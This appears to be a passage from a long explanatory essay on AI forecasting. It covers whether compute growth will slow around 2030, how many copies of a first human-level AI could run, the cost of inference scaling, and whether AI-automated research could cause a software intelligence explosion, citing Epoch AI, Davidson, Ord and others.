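Researchers disagree more about whether algorithms would keep improving if compute grew more slowly. Gundlach's team removed innovations one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. With others from published studies included, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100 at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and others estimated for 2012 to 2023.

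Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before transformers, many language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating both designs' results to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A second change, in how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data, also helps more at larger scale. Measured in orders of magnitude, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and this second change account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain they reconstruct.

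Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from developers combining more compute with a few good ideas. Shulman warned in the 2023 interview that some software gains would be impossible without enough chips for a big training run. Developers with small compute budgets saw much less progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled only about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

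These results involve a lot of extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor of 350 considerably. The experiments also cover innovations only through 2023, so they leave out the training methods behind reasoning models.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to expect less of a slowdown. Barnett estimated the compute that researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in two recent language models. Half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

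But counting innovations doesn't show how much each one contributed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago study which found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Even an idea that someone can find with eight chips may be worth little until developers use it on a huge cluster. Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much.

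### Human-level AI by 2030, or a slowdown

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026), builds on the same idea as Shulman's argument. It argues that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI becomes good enough by then to sustain its own progress, or progress slows, though it calls this a slight simplification.

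Several things could limit growth, and they would not all do so at the same time or to the same extent.

Money limits the growth of compute because training costs are rising so quickly. If the cost of the largest training run rises 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, it will reach about $260 billion in 2030. By the article's figures, a cluster costs roughly ten times as much as one training run on it, so the hardware would cost about $2.6 trillion. Epoch AI expects companies together to be investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI in 2026, almost 1% of world output. 80,000 Hours thinks such clusters could still become affordable, because on current trends AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars within one to three years.

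The largest developers are also growing by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If both companies quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, which seems possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

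Chip production may be harder to expand than budgets. Nearly all leading AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, and 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Using the other half would allow one more doubling, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Further growth requires new factories with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year. Sales are still growing much faster than this projection. Epoch AI reports that the computing power shipped in Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

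Electricity seems more likely to delay growth than to stop it. At the current rate of sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Building enough power plants to supply them would take years, and local opposition or a shortage of skilled workers could slow it further. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it.

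Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that, on this trend, they will last a year by around 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. If nothing replaces this source of growth, training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would grow by about 3.6 times a year instead.

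Running out of text matters less than it seemed to a few years ago. Developers can have a model attempt thousands of mathematical problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less well for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. This method used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so the compute it uses can no longer grow much faster than total training compute.

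The supply of researchers could also run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and no field can grow that fast for long unless AI takes over much of the research.

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that current trends appear set to continue through 2030. Its analysis of the largest developers suggests that their compute growth could slow sooner, once they can no longer gain share of compute from other companies. Epoch does not predict a sudden stop in either source. Even if companies stop increasing their investment, the new chips they add each year keep total compute growing for some time.

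### Outcomes between the two

The claim that growth in compute will slow around 2030 is therefore probably right, but human-level AI could still arrive during the slowdown. Suppose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, then more slowly. If physical compute then grows by 50% a year and algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic improvement also slows, to about 1.3-fold a year, effective compute only about doubles each year. The table shows when supply reaches the requirement, first with probability spread evenly over the remaining 12 orders of magnitude, and then with the forecaster's distribution after she accounts for today's strong results.

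| Distribution and later growth | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | After 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 4.5-fold a year | 29% | 54% | 16% |
| Even spread, doubling each year | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| After strong results, 4.5-fold a year | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| After strong results, doubling each year | 49% | 36% | 15% |

This example is invented, its figures are rounded, and a real slowdown would be more gradual. But in every row, the chance of arrival in the 2030s is at least 25%. This is because the 2030s contain ten years and only three remain before 2030, although arrival is much less likely in a slow year than in a fast one.

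The article itself allows for this possibility. It very roughly gives 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to all other outcomes, and says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. In the medium scenario, growth has started to slow, but AI is already close enough to being transformative that it soon takes over programming research software. After that, progress might speed up again within a year, or takeoff might last 3 to 10 years.

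AI's skills could also stay as uneven as they are now. People would then spend most of their time on the work that AI can't do. If programming is half of an engineer's job and AI makes that half ten times as fast, she gets only about 1.8 times as much done.

### A requirement beyond the slowdown

Suppose the requirement is eight orders of magnitude above today's supply. In the example, developers cover 3.5 of those orders of magnitude before 2030, leaving 4.5. If effective compute doubles each year after that, the rest takes 15 years, and human-level AI arrives around 2045. If effective compute grows 4.5-fold each year instead, human-level AI arrives around 2037.

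In the meantime, people would use AI below human level. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which such AI automates a great deal of clearly defined work, but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. Once AI has taken over the tasks it can do, its revenue stops growing. Free models catch up with the best commercial ones, profits fall, and companies find it harder to pay for larger training runs, which could make the slowdown worse.

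Takeoff would probably also be slow. If effective compute only doubles each year, crossing Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would take more than 13 years instead of 3.4. AI that speeds up its own development could shorten this considerably.

A late discovery could suddenly end this slow approach. 80,000 Hours suggests that fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the transformer, occur about once every ten years. If so, a slow period of 15 to 20 years would contain one or two of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training about 77 times as compute-efficient at the scale of 2017 and several hundred times at the scale of 2023. Developers received the full benefit only gradually, because they first had to build bigger clusters. If someone finds a similar algorithm in 2040, the clusters will already exist. A 350-fold gain would then equal more than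 eight years of progress at the slow rate, and developers could get it from their next training run.

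## How many copies the first system could run

Training a human-level system and running it have separate compute requirements. The machines used for training are free again when training ends, so a project that had barely enough compute to train the first system may still be able to run thousands of copies of it that same day.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a developer trains the first human-level system with 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines then work at an average rate of

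10²⁷ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The same machines can run about 116,000 copies at human speed if each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and about 116 if each needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The reason for the difference is how much experience the training run contained. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 10²⁷ FLOP pays for 10¹² seconds of experience, or about 32,000 years. Machines that get through 32,000 years in 100 days are already doing as much computation as 116,000 copies working side by side. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same training run contains only 32 years, roughly one human lifetime. If a second of experience costs the same in training as in use,

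copies = seconds of experience in training / seconds that training takes.

A system that needs an enormous amount of experience to learn, as today's models do, leaves a large surplus of compute for running copies once it is trained, but a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not. Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm is an example of the second kind, since it trains and runs on a single gaming card. The millions of copies in his scenario would run on the world's other chips, which weren't used for training.

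For language models, the usual unit is the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, explains how Davidson counted copies of GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which means the training hardware performed 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each of the model's parameters, and he assumed 500 billion parameters, so that hardware could produce about three million tokens per second. He took ten tokens per second as a generous figure for everything one person writes, says and thinks, which gives 300,000 copies. At an average typist's speed of a little over one token per second, the count would be 2.6 million.

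### Memory, speed and other machines

The calculation assumes that chips are as productive when they run a system as when they train one, but they are usually less productive when running it. For GPT-5, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak rate when running the model. If chips reach 40% of their peak rate in training and 10% when running the system, the number of copies falls from 116,000 to 29,000.

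Memory is one of the main limits on how many copies can run. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself. The chip's fast memory has to hold a record of what the agent has read and done, and the chip has to read that record for every new token. The machines can run out of memory, or fail to move data fast enough, while much of their arithmetic capacity is idle. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that the amount of memory agents need for each FLOP varies substantially with the task and the model.

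Epoch AI has an index of how many AI agents the world's chips could run, assuming each agent has a stored record of 262,000 tokens and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, says that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's new chips have much better memory and connections, and a GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as the older H200. These figures are calculated, and in a check with one real model, the GB300 reached about half of what the index predicted. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because the next generation of chips should bring only about a 2.2-fold gain.

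Copies can also differ in speed. 1,000 copies at human speed use as many FLOP as 100 copies at ten times that speed. The fast copies are better for a task whose steps must be done in order, such as a long proof, but the slow ones are just as good for answering separate letters. Copies don't sleep, so in his interview with Patel, Shulman counted their working week as 168 hours, about four times a person's.

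But the developer owns more machines than the training run used. At 40% of peak speed, the run in the example takes about 145,000 H100 chips, and OpenAI had nearly twelve times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer might also rent more, since older chips that are no longer useful for training can still run a finished model. *Counting AGIs* doubts that this would add much, because rivals would bid for the same chips and a government might forbid outside machines for security reasons.

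Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 uses the same amount of compute as the example, about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is enough for roughly 100,000 workers. Epoch AI prefers to count tokens, and estimates that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion a day. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines these two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do.

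The table adds three forecasts. One is from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one is from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, and one is calculated from memory supplies and summarised in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Number of copies or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPT-4 on the machines that trained it | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, by brain FLOP/s | OpenAI's chips for running models | 100,000 |
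| Epoch AI, by tokens and tasks | The same chips running GPT-5 | 7 million |
| Amodei | A powerful system on the machines that trained it, around 2027 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| AI 2027 | 6% of the leading developer's compute at the end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, by memory | All the AI memory shipped through 2027 | 33 to 171 million |

Most of these numbers are large, but they depend on how much compute one copy needs to do an hour of human work, which nobody can measure until such a system exists.

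### Whether the copies make takeoff fast

AI Impacts describes an argument that this surplus of hardware is enough to cause a sudden jump. Developers use compute to search for a good design, train a system of that design, and run the trained system. Searching seems to take much more compute than training, and training much more than running. So by the time the search succeeds, developers must have enough hardware to do a great deal of training, and then to run a vast number of copies.

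Shulman said in 2023 that chip factories were making tens of millions of advanced graphics chips a year. If each chip ran software as efficient as the human brain, it could do the work of 40 or more people, partly because it would work long hours and partly because it would match the best experts. The workforce improving AI would then grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions.

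AI Impacts answers that new copies mostly replace copies of something slightly worse, as it also argues about audio players. The day before the 116,000 human-level copies start work, similar machines are running a similar number of systems that are almost as good. The number of copies is high on both days, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Shulman doesn't really disagree. He said that human-level AI would come "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", which has to begin with weaker AI. Before then, developers would use thousands of runs of a weaker model in place of one worker, for instance by having it answer a question many times and taking the most common answer. On this view, being able to run many copies makes AI useful earlier and spreads the change over a longer period.

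The reply fails if there is no slightly worse system to replace. AI Impacts mentions two such cases. The search might turn up a design much better than the ones before it, or the first design that works at all might already be far better than any other way of doing the job. Both are versions of the sudden discovery that Byrnes expects.

AI Impacts also admits that it may have missed a stronger form of the argument. One possible version is that a small improvement in ability matters a great deal if it removes the last need for people. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and chips for 116,000 copies of an AI that does 95% of an engineer's job. People have to do the other 5%, so each engineer gets 20 times as much done, and the company has the output of 20,000 engineers. Most of its chips are idle. A slightly better AI that can do the whole job immediately raises the output to that of 116,000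 engineers, almost six times as much.

With 10,000 engineers, however, the weaker AI would already have kept every chip busy, so the better one would add very little. Copying therefore causes a jump only if people, not chips, were the scarce resource beforehand. Chips seem to be scarce at present. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that, on current trends, a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long records to store. A developer that wanted to run a new system on all its machines would have to take them from paying customers using the previous one.

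### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have also been able to use the surplus compute for reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models tend to do better the longer the chain is, but writing long chains takes much more compute per answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) worked out what this means for the first human-level systems.

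Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from studies suggesting that ten times as much inference compute on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much training compute. He suggests a rule of thumb, with everything in orders of magnitude:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute.

If developers reach human level by using 100 times as much compute on each task, they can run only 1% as many copies as if they had reached it through training alone, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Each copy also costs up to 100 times as much, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Ord sees an advantage in this, because researchers could study such systems, and political leaders could see them at work, before the systems changed the world.

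The rule also shows why developers would accept so few copies. In the example, 100 times as much inference can replace 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute. The developer could therefore train with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁷ and let each copy reason for 100 times as long. If effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the developer would reach human level about 14 months sooner. But each copy would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the machines that trained the model could run only 46 copies.

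| | Training alone | 100 times as much inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute to run one copy | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Copies on the training machines | 116,000 | 46 |
| Arrival | As planned | About 14 months earlier |

Developers in a race will usually prefer the second column. Davidson noticed this before reasoning models existed. According to *Counting AGIs*, he considered a system that takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, and found that the developer could run about three trillion copies for research on AI software. He took this as a sign that human-level AI would arrive earlier than the training requirement implied, since developers could make up for a smaller training run by using some of that surplus compute to run the system.

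The trade has limits. Ord notes that many methods stop helping after a certain amount of extra inference, and that extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer or when the task would take a person a long time. Developers can also vary the amount by task, using 1,000 times the normal compute for a hard mathematical problem and none extra for an easy question. So the first human-level system might be expensive and limited to few copies only when doing its most difficult work.

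Part of Ord's scenario is out of date. He wrote when news reports suggested that larger training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains, and he considered what would happen if training runs stayed near the size of GPT-4's. They have since grown more than twentyfold, so developers have increased both training and inference compute.

He also describes a way to reduce the compute a system needs to run. AlphaGo Zero chose each move by running its network thousands of times to look ahead. Its makers then trained the network to predict the result of that search, so it could play better with less searching, and repeated the process. If this works for general reasoning, developers can use a slow system that needs a lot of compute to train a faster one that needs less.

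### How long the first system stays expensive

Ord argued in a later essay that the cost of inference will be a lasting burden. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. He thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which every user must pay for. He calculated from a chart that OpenAI published with o1 that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

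Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the burden is unlikely to last. The chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and better training methods could change the slope. More importantly, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models need fewer steps to reach an answer, and chips improve. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold annual decline would cut the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

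The evidence depends on whether one measures the price of a token or of a finished task. Token prices have fallen sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with a later model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge and cost about $0.04. The price fell about 500-fold in less than three years. But if tokens become ten times cheaper and a new model uses 30 times as many for a task, the task costs three times as much.

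Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same result. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only five million. The number of tokens fell nearly ninefold, but each token was more expensive, so the cost fell threefold, a rate of fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 newsletter that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year.

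Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running many models on standard tests. It found that the price of any given score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in the best scores had required models that cost more to run. A system that had just reached human level would be expensive to run at first, and its price would then start to fall.

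The initial cost of running the system is less clear. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bills have risen partly because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. In a reply to worries about cost, it estimates that the best models complete tasks at the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks got longer. The limit here is METR's time horizon, the task length at which half of the attempts fail. Users therefore also have to pay for failed attempts and for somebody to check the results.

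If a worker costs $100 an hour, an AI that costs 3% as much does an hour of her work for $3. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went on such work, it would buy roughly as much labour as 6.7 million people working 2,000 hours a year. If the AI cost three times as much as the worker, which is the kind of case Ord has in mind, the same money would buy the work of about 67,000 people.

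Even a very expensive system would not stay rare for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the five- to tenfold annual fall in cost estimated by Epoch AI, this would multiply the number of copies by 12.5 to 25 each year. The 46 copies in the example would become about 600 to 1,200 after one year and reach 116,000 in about two and a half to three years. The true pace may be somewhat slower, because both estimates include some of the same gains from better chips. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones are more brittle than their test scores suggest, and that models below a certain size may not be capable of general work.

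## Whether progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

If the first human-level system needs all of the developer's compute, the compute argument points to a moderate takeoff, because further progress has to wait for new chips. But the developer can set the copies it runs to work on AI software. If the copies halve the compute each one needs, the developer gains a surplus, because the same chips can run twice as many copies.

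*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without new hardware. Better software lets the developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

### A model of the feedback loop

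Eth and Davidson start with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Progress slows down if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 for the third. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling is quicker still. Efficiency would then become infinite eight months after the start, so the model must stop applying before then.

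They describe the balance with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *S* is the quality of the software and *R* is the total research,

*S* ∝ *R*ʳ.

To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it. So it takes

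2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With *r* = 1.2, this is 0.89, and each doubling is 11% shorter than the last. With *r* = 0.8, it is 1.19, and each doubling is 19% longer.

These differences build up slowly. After five doublings, the software is 32 times as efficient, but the pace of progress has risen only 1.8-fold if *r* = 1.2, or fallen 2.4-fold if *r* = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

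| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times as efficient | Time until it is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7 months | 25 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | A little over 3 months |

With these numbers, a developer that had no surplus at arrival has a 32-fold surplus four to seven months later, whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1. So a lack of surplus at arrival implies a slow takeoff only if *r* is far below 1 or the first doubling takes a long time.

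Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software already doubles about every six months. They suggest that a huge automated workforce would shorten this to roughly a month or two. But if the first human-level systems are so expensive that the developer can run only a few dozen, as in Ord's scenario, the first doubling might still take six months. A 32-fold improvement would then take two years with *r* = 1.2 and more than three and a half with *r* = 0.8. Early on, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether *r* is above or below 1.

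### The width of the keyhole

This model gives a way to check Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would pass through a moderate pace only by hitting a tiny keyhole. He is right that perfectly steady exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1. But if *r* is 1.05, people would need a long time to notice the difference. When software improves by *n* orders of magnitude, the pace of progress changes by a factor of

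10^(n × |1/r − 1|),

so the range of *r* that looks roughly steady depends on how far the improvement goes.

| Total improvement in software | Pace changes less than threefold if r is between | Pace changes less than tenfold if r is between |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 0.76 and 1.46 | 0.60 and 3.0 |
| 10,000 times | 0.89 and 1.14 | 0.80 and 1.33 |
| 100 million times | 0.94 and 1.06 | 0.89 and 1.14 |

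A tenfold change is large, since it would turn monthly doublings into one every three days or one every ten months. Even by the stricter threefold standard, the keyhole is wide for the first few doublings. It becomes narrow only if self-improvement continues for many orders of magnitude with *r* constant throughout.

People could also control the pace of AI progress deliberately. Eth and Davidson suggest that the public might demand restrictions whenever progress seemed too fast and lift them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Such adjustments, like those Fermi's team used to hit its narrow range, could hold the pace close to steady even if *r* would otherwise be well above 1.

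### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analyses of this kind. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

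A much rougher estimate covers algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That would put *r* at around 4, but Eth and Davidson don't trust this estimate much.

They then adjust these numbers because most of the data leave out post-training and don't count new abilities. Accounting for either could as much as double *r*, which leads them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because the data come from years in which researchers had more chips every year.

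On a logarithmic scale, 1 is exactly in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether progress would speed up or slow down. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly on that scale should give a substantial chance, 37%, that the pace changes less than tenfold while software improves by four orders of magnitude.

The biggest weakness of the estimates is that they credit people with progress that may have come from chips. A discussion between Greenblatt and Mallen and their readers contains enough figures to show how much this matters. Greenblatt estimates that language-model algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while the compute available grows fourfold and the labour of researchers 1.6-fold, after allowing for people getting in each other's way. If labour deserves all the credit for a 3.5-fold improvement, *r* is

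ln 3.5 / ln 1.6 ≈ 2.7.

But Greenblatt also guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This means research effort is proportional to compute^0.4 × labour^0.6, and effort has grown by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3 times a year. Dividing the logarithms again gives 1.5 for compute and labour together. On a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows, so *r* is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

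The same history therefore gives 2.7 or 0.9, depending on how one divides the credit. Greenblatt thinks that doubling efficiency slightly more than doubles the useful labour, which would raise the second figure to about 1. He reads the numbers as a little more favourable to acceleration, and gives a roughly 50% chance of a self-accelerating software loop that gains at least 500-fold in effective compute over the normal trend. A reader objected that AI has always advanced through more chips, more spending and better algorithms together, and saw no reason for algorithms to start improving much faster than the rest now.

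The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research, because their average quality may have changed. Most of the studies measure how much compute developers need to train a system, but the number of copies they can run depends on how much compute each copy uses. And the assumption that each doubling of research brings a fixed number of software doublings rests largely on analogies with solar panels, transistors and economic growth. Eth and Davidson list this assumption among those that could overturn their conclusion if wrong.

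### Whether researchers would run out of experiments

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour always helps, even if compute stays the same. Sceptics doubt this because AI is an experimental science. If a million brilliant researchers have to share the chips that a thousand used before, most of them may be waiting to run their experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other in research. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a firm minimising its research costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits research effort however much labour is added.

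In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that if σ is above 1, a software loop can accelerate as long as the gain in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

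They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tried two versions of the model:

- In the first, what matters is the raw amount of research compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.
- In the second, what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour then can't replace experiments at all.

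The results differ because prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, and companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a single experiment near that size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

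Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements.

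Davidson had answered the argument about large experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen sharply over ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. Researchers may be able to learn enough from small experiments, which take less compute as algorithms improve.

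This is a good point against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. But if most of the historical gain came from a few ideas that help more at larger scale, as Gundlach's team found, progress could still slow once scale stops growing.

Davidson's other main argument is that low values of σ have implausible consequences. If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, one can calculate how much faster AI software would improve with today's chips and an unlimited supply of perfect researchers.

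| σ | Highest possible speed compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson thinks a limit below tenfold is implausible. Unlimited researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and improve every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of this. The manufacturing studies also cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while a software explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. And they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times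 as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the loop while AI labour grows to 1,000 times the human contribution, but could well slow it by the time AI labour reaches 100,000 times. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, meaning a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. A takeoff could fall far short of that gain and still be fast by most standards.

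Training takes time as well as chips. If software efficiency doubles every two weeks and a training run lasts three months, six doublings pass before the developer can put the first of them into a new model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each gain to shorten the run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the next run can take a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. Developers can also improve a finished model through post-training. Retraining therefore probably delays an explosion but doesn't prevent one, though nobody has tested how short a useful training run can become.

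### The evidence of 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the question and concludes that such an explosion is possible and that the evidence is preliminary. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the review isn't an independent check on their work.

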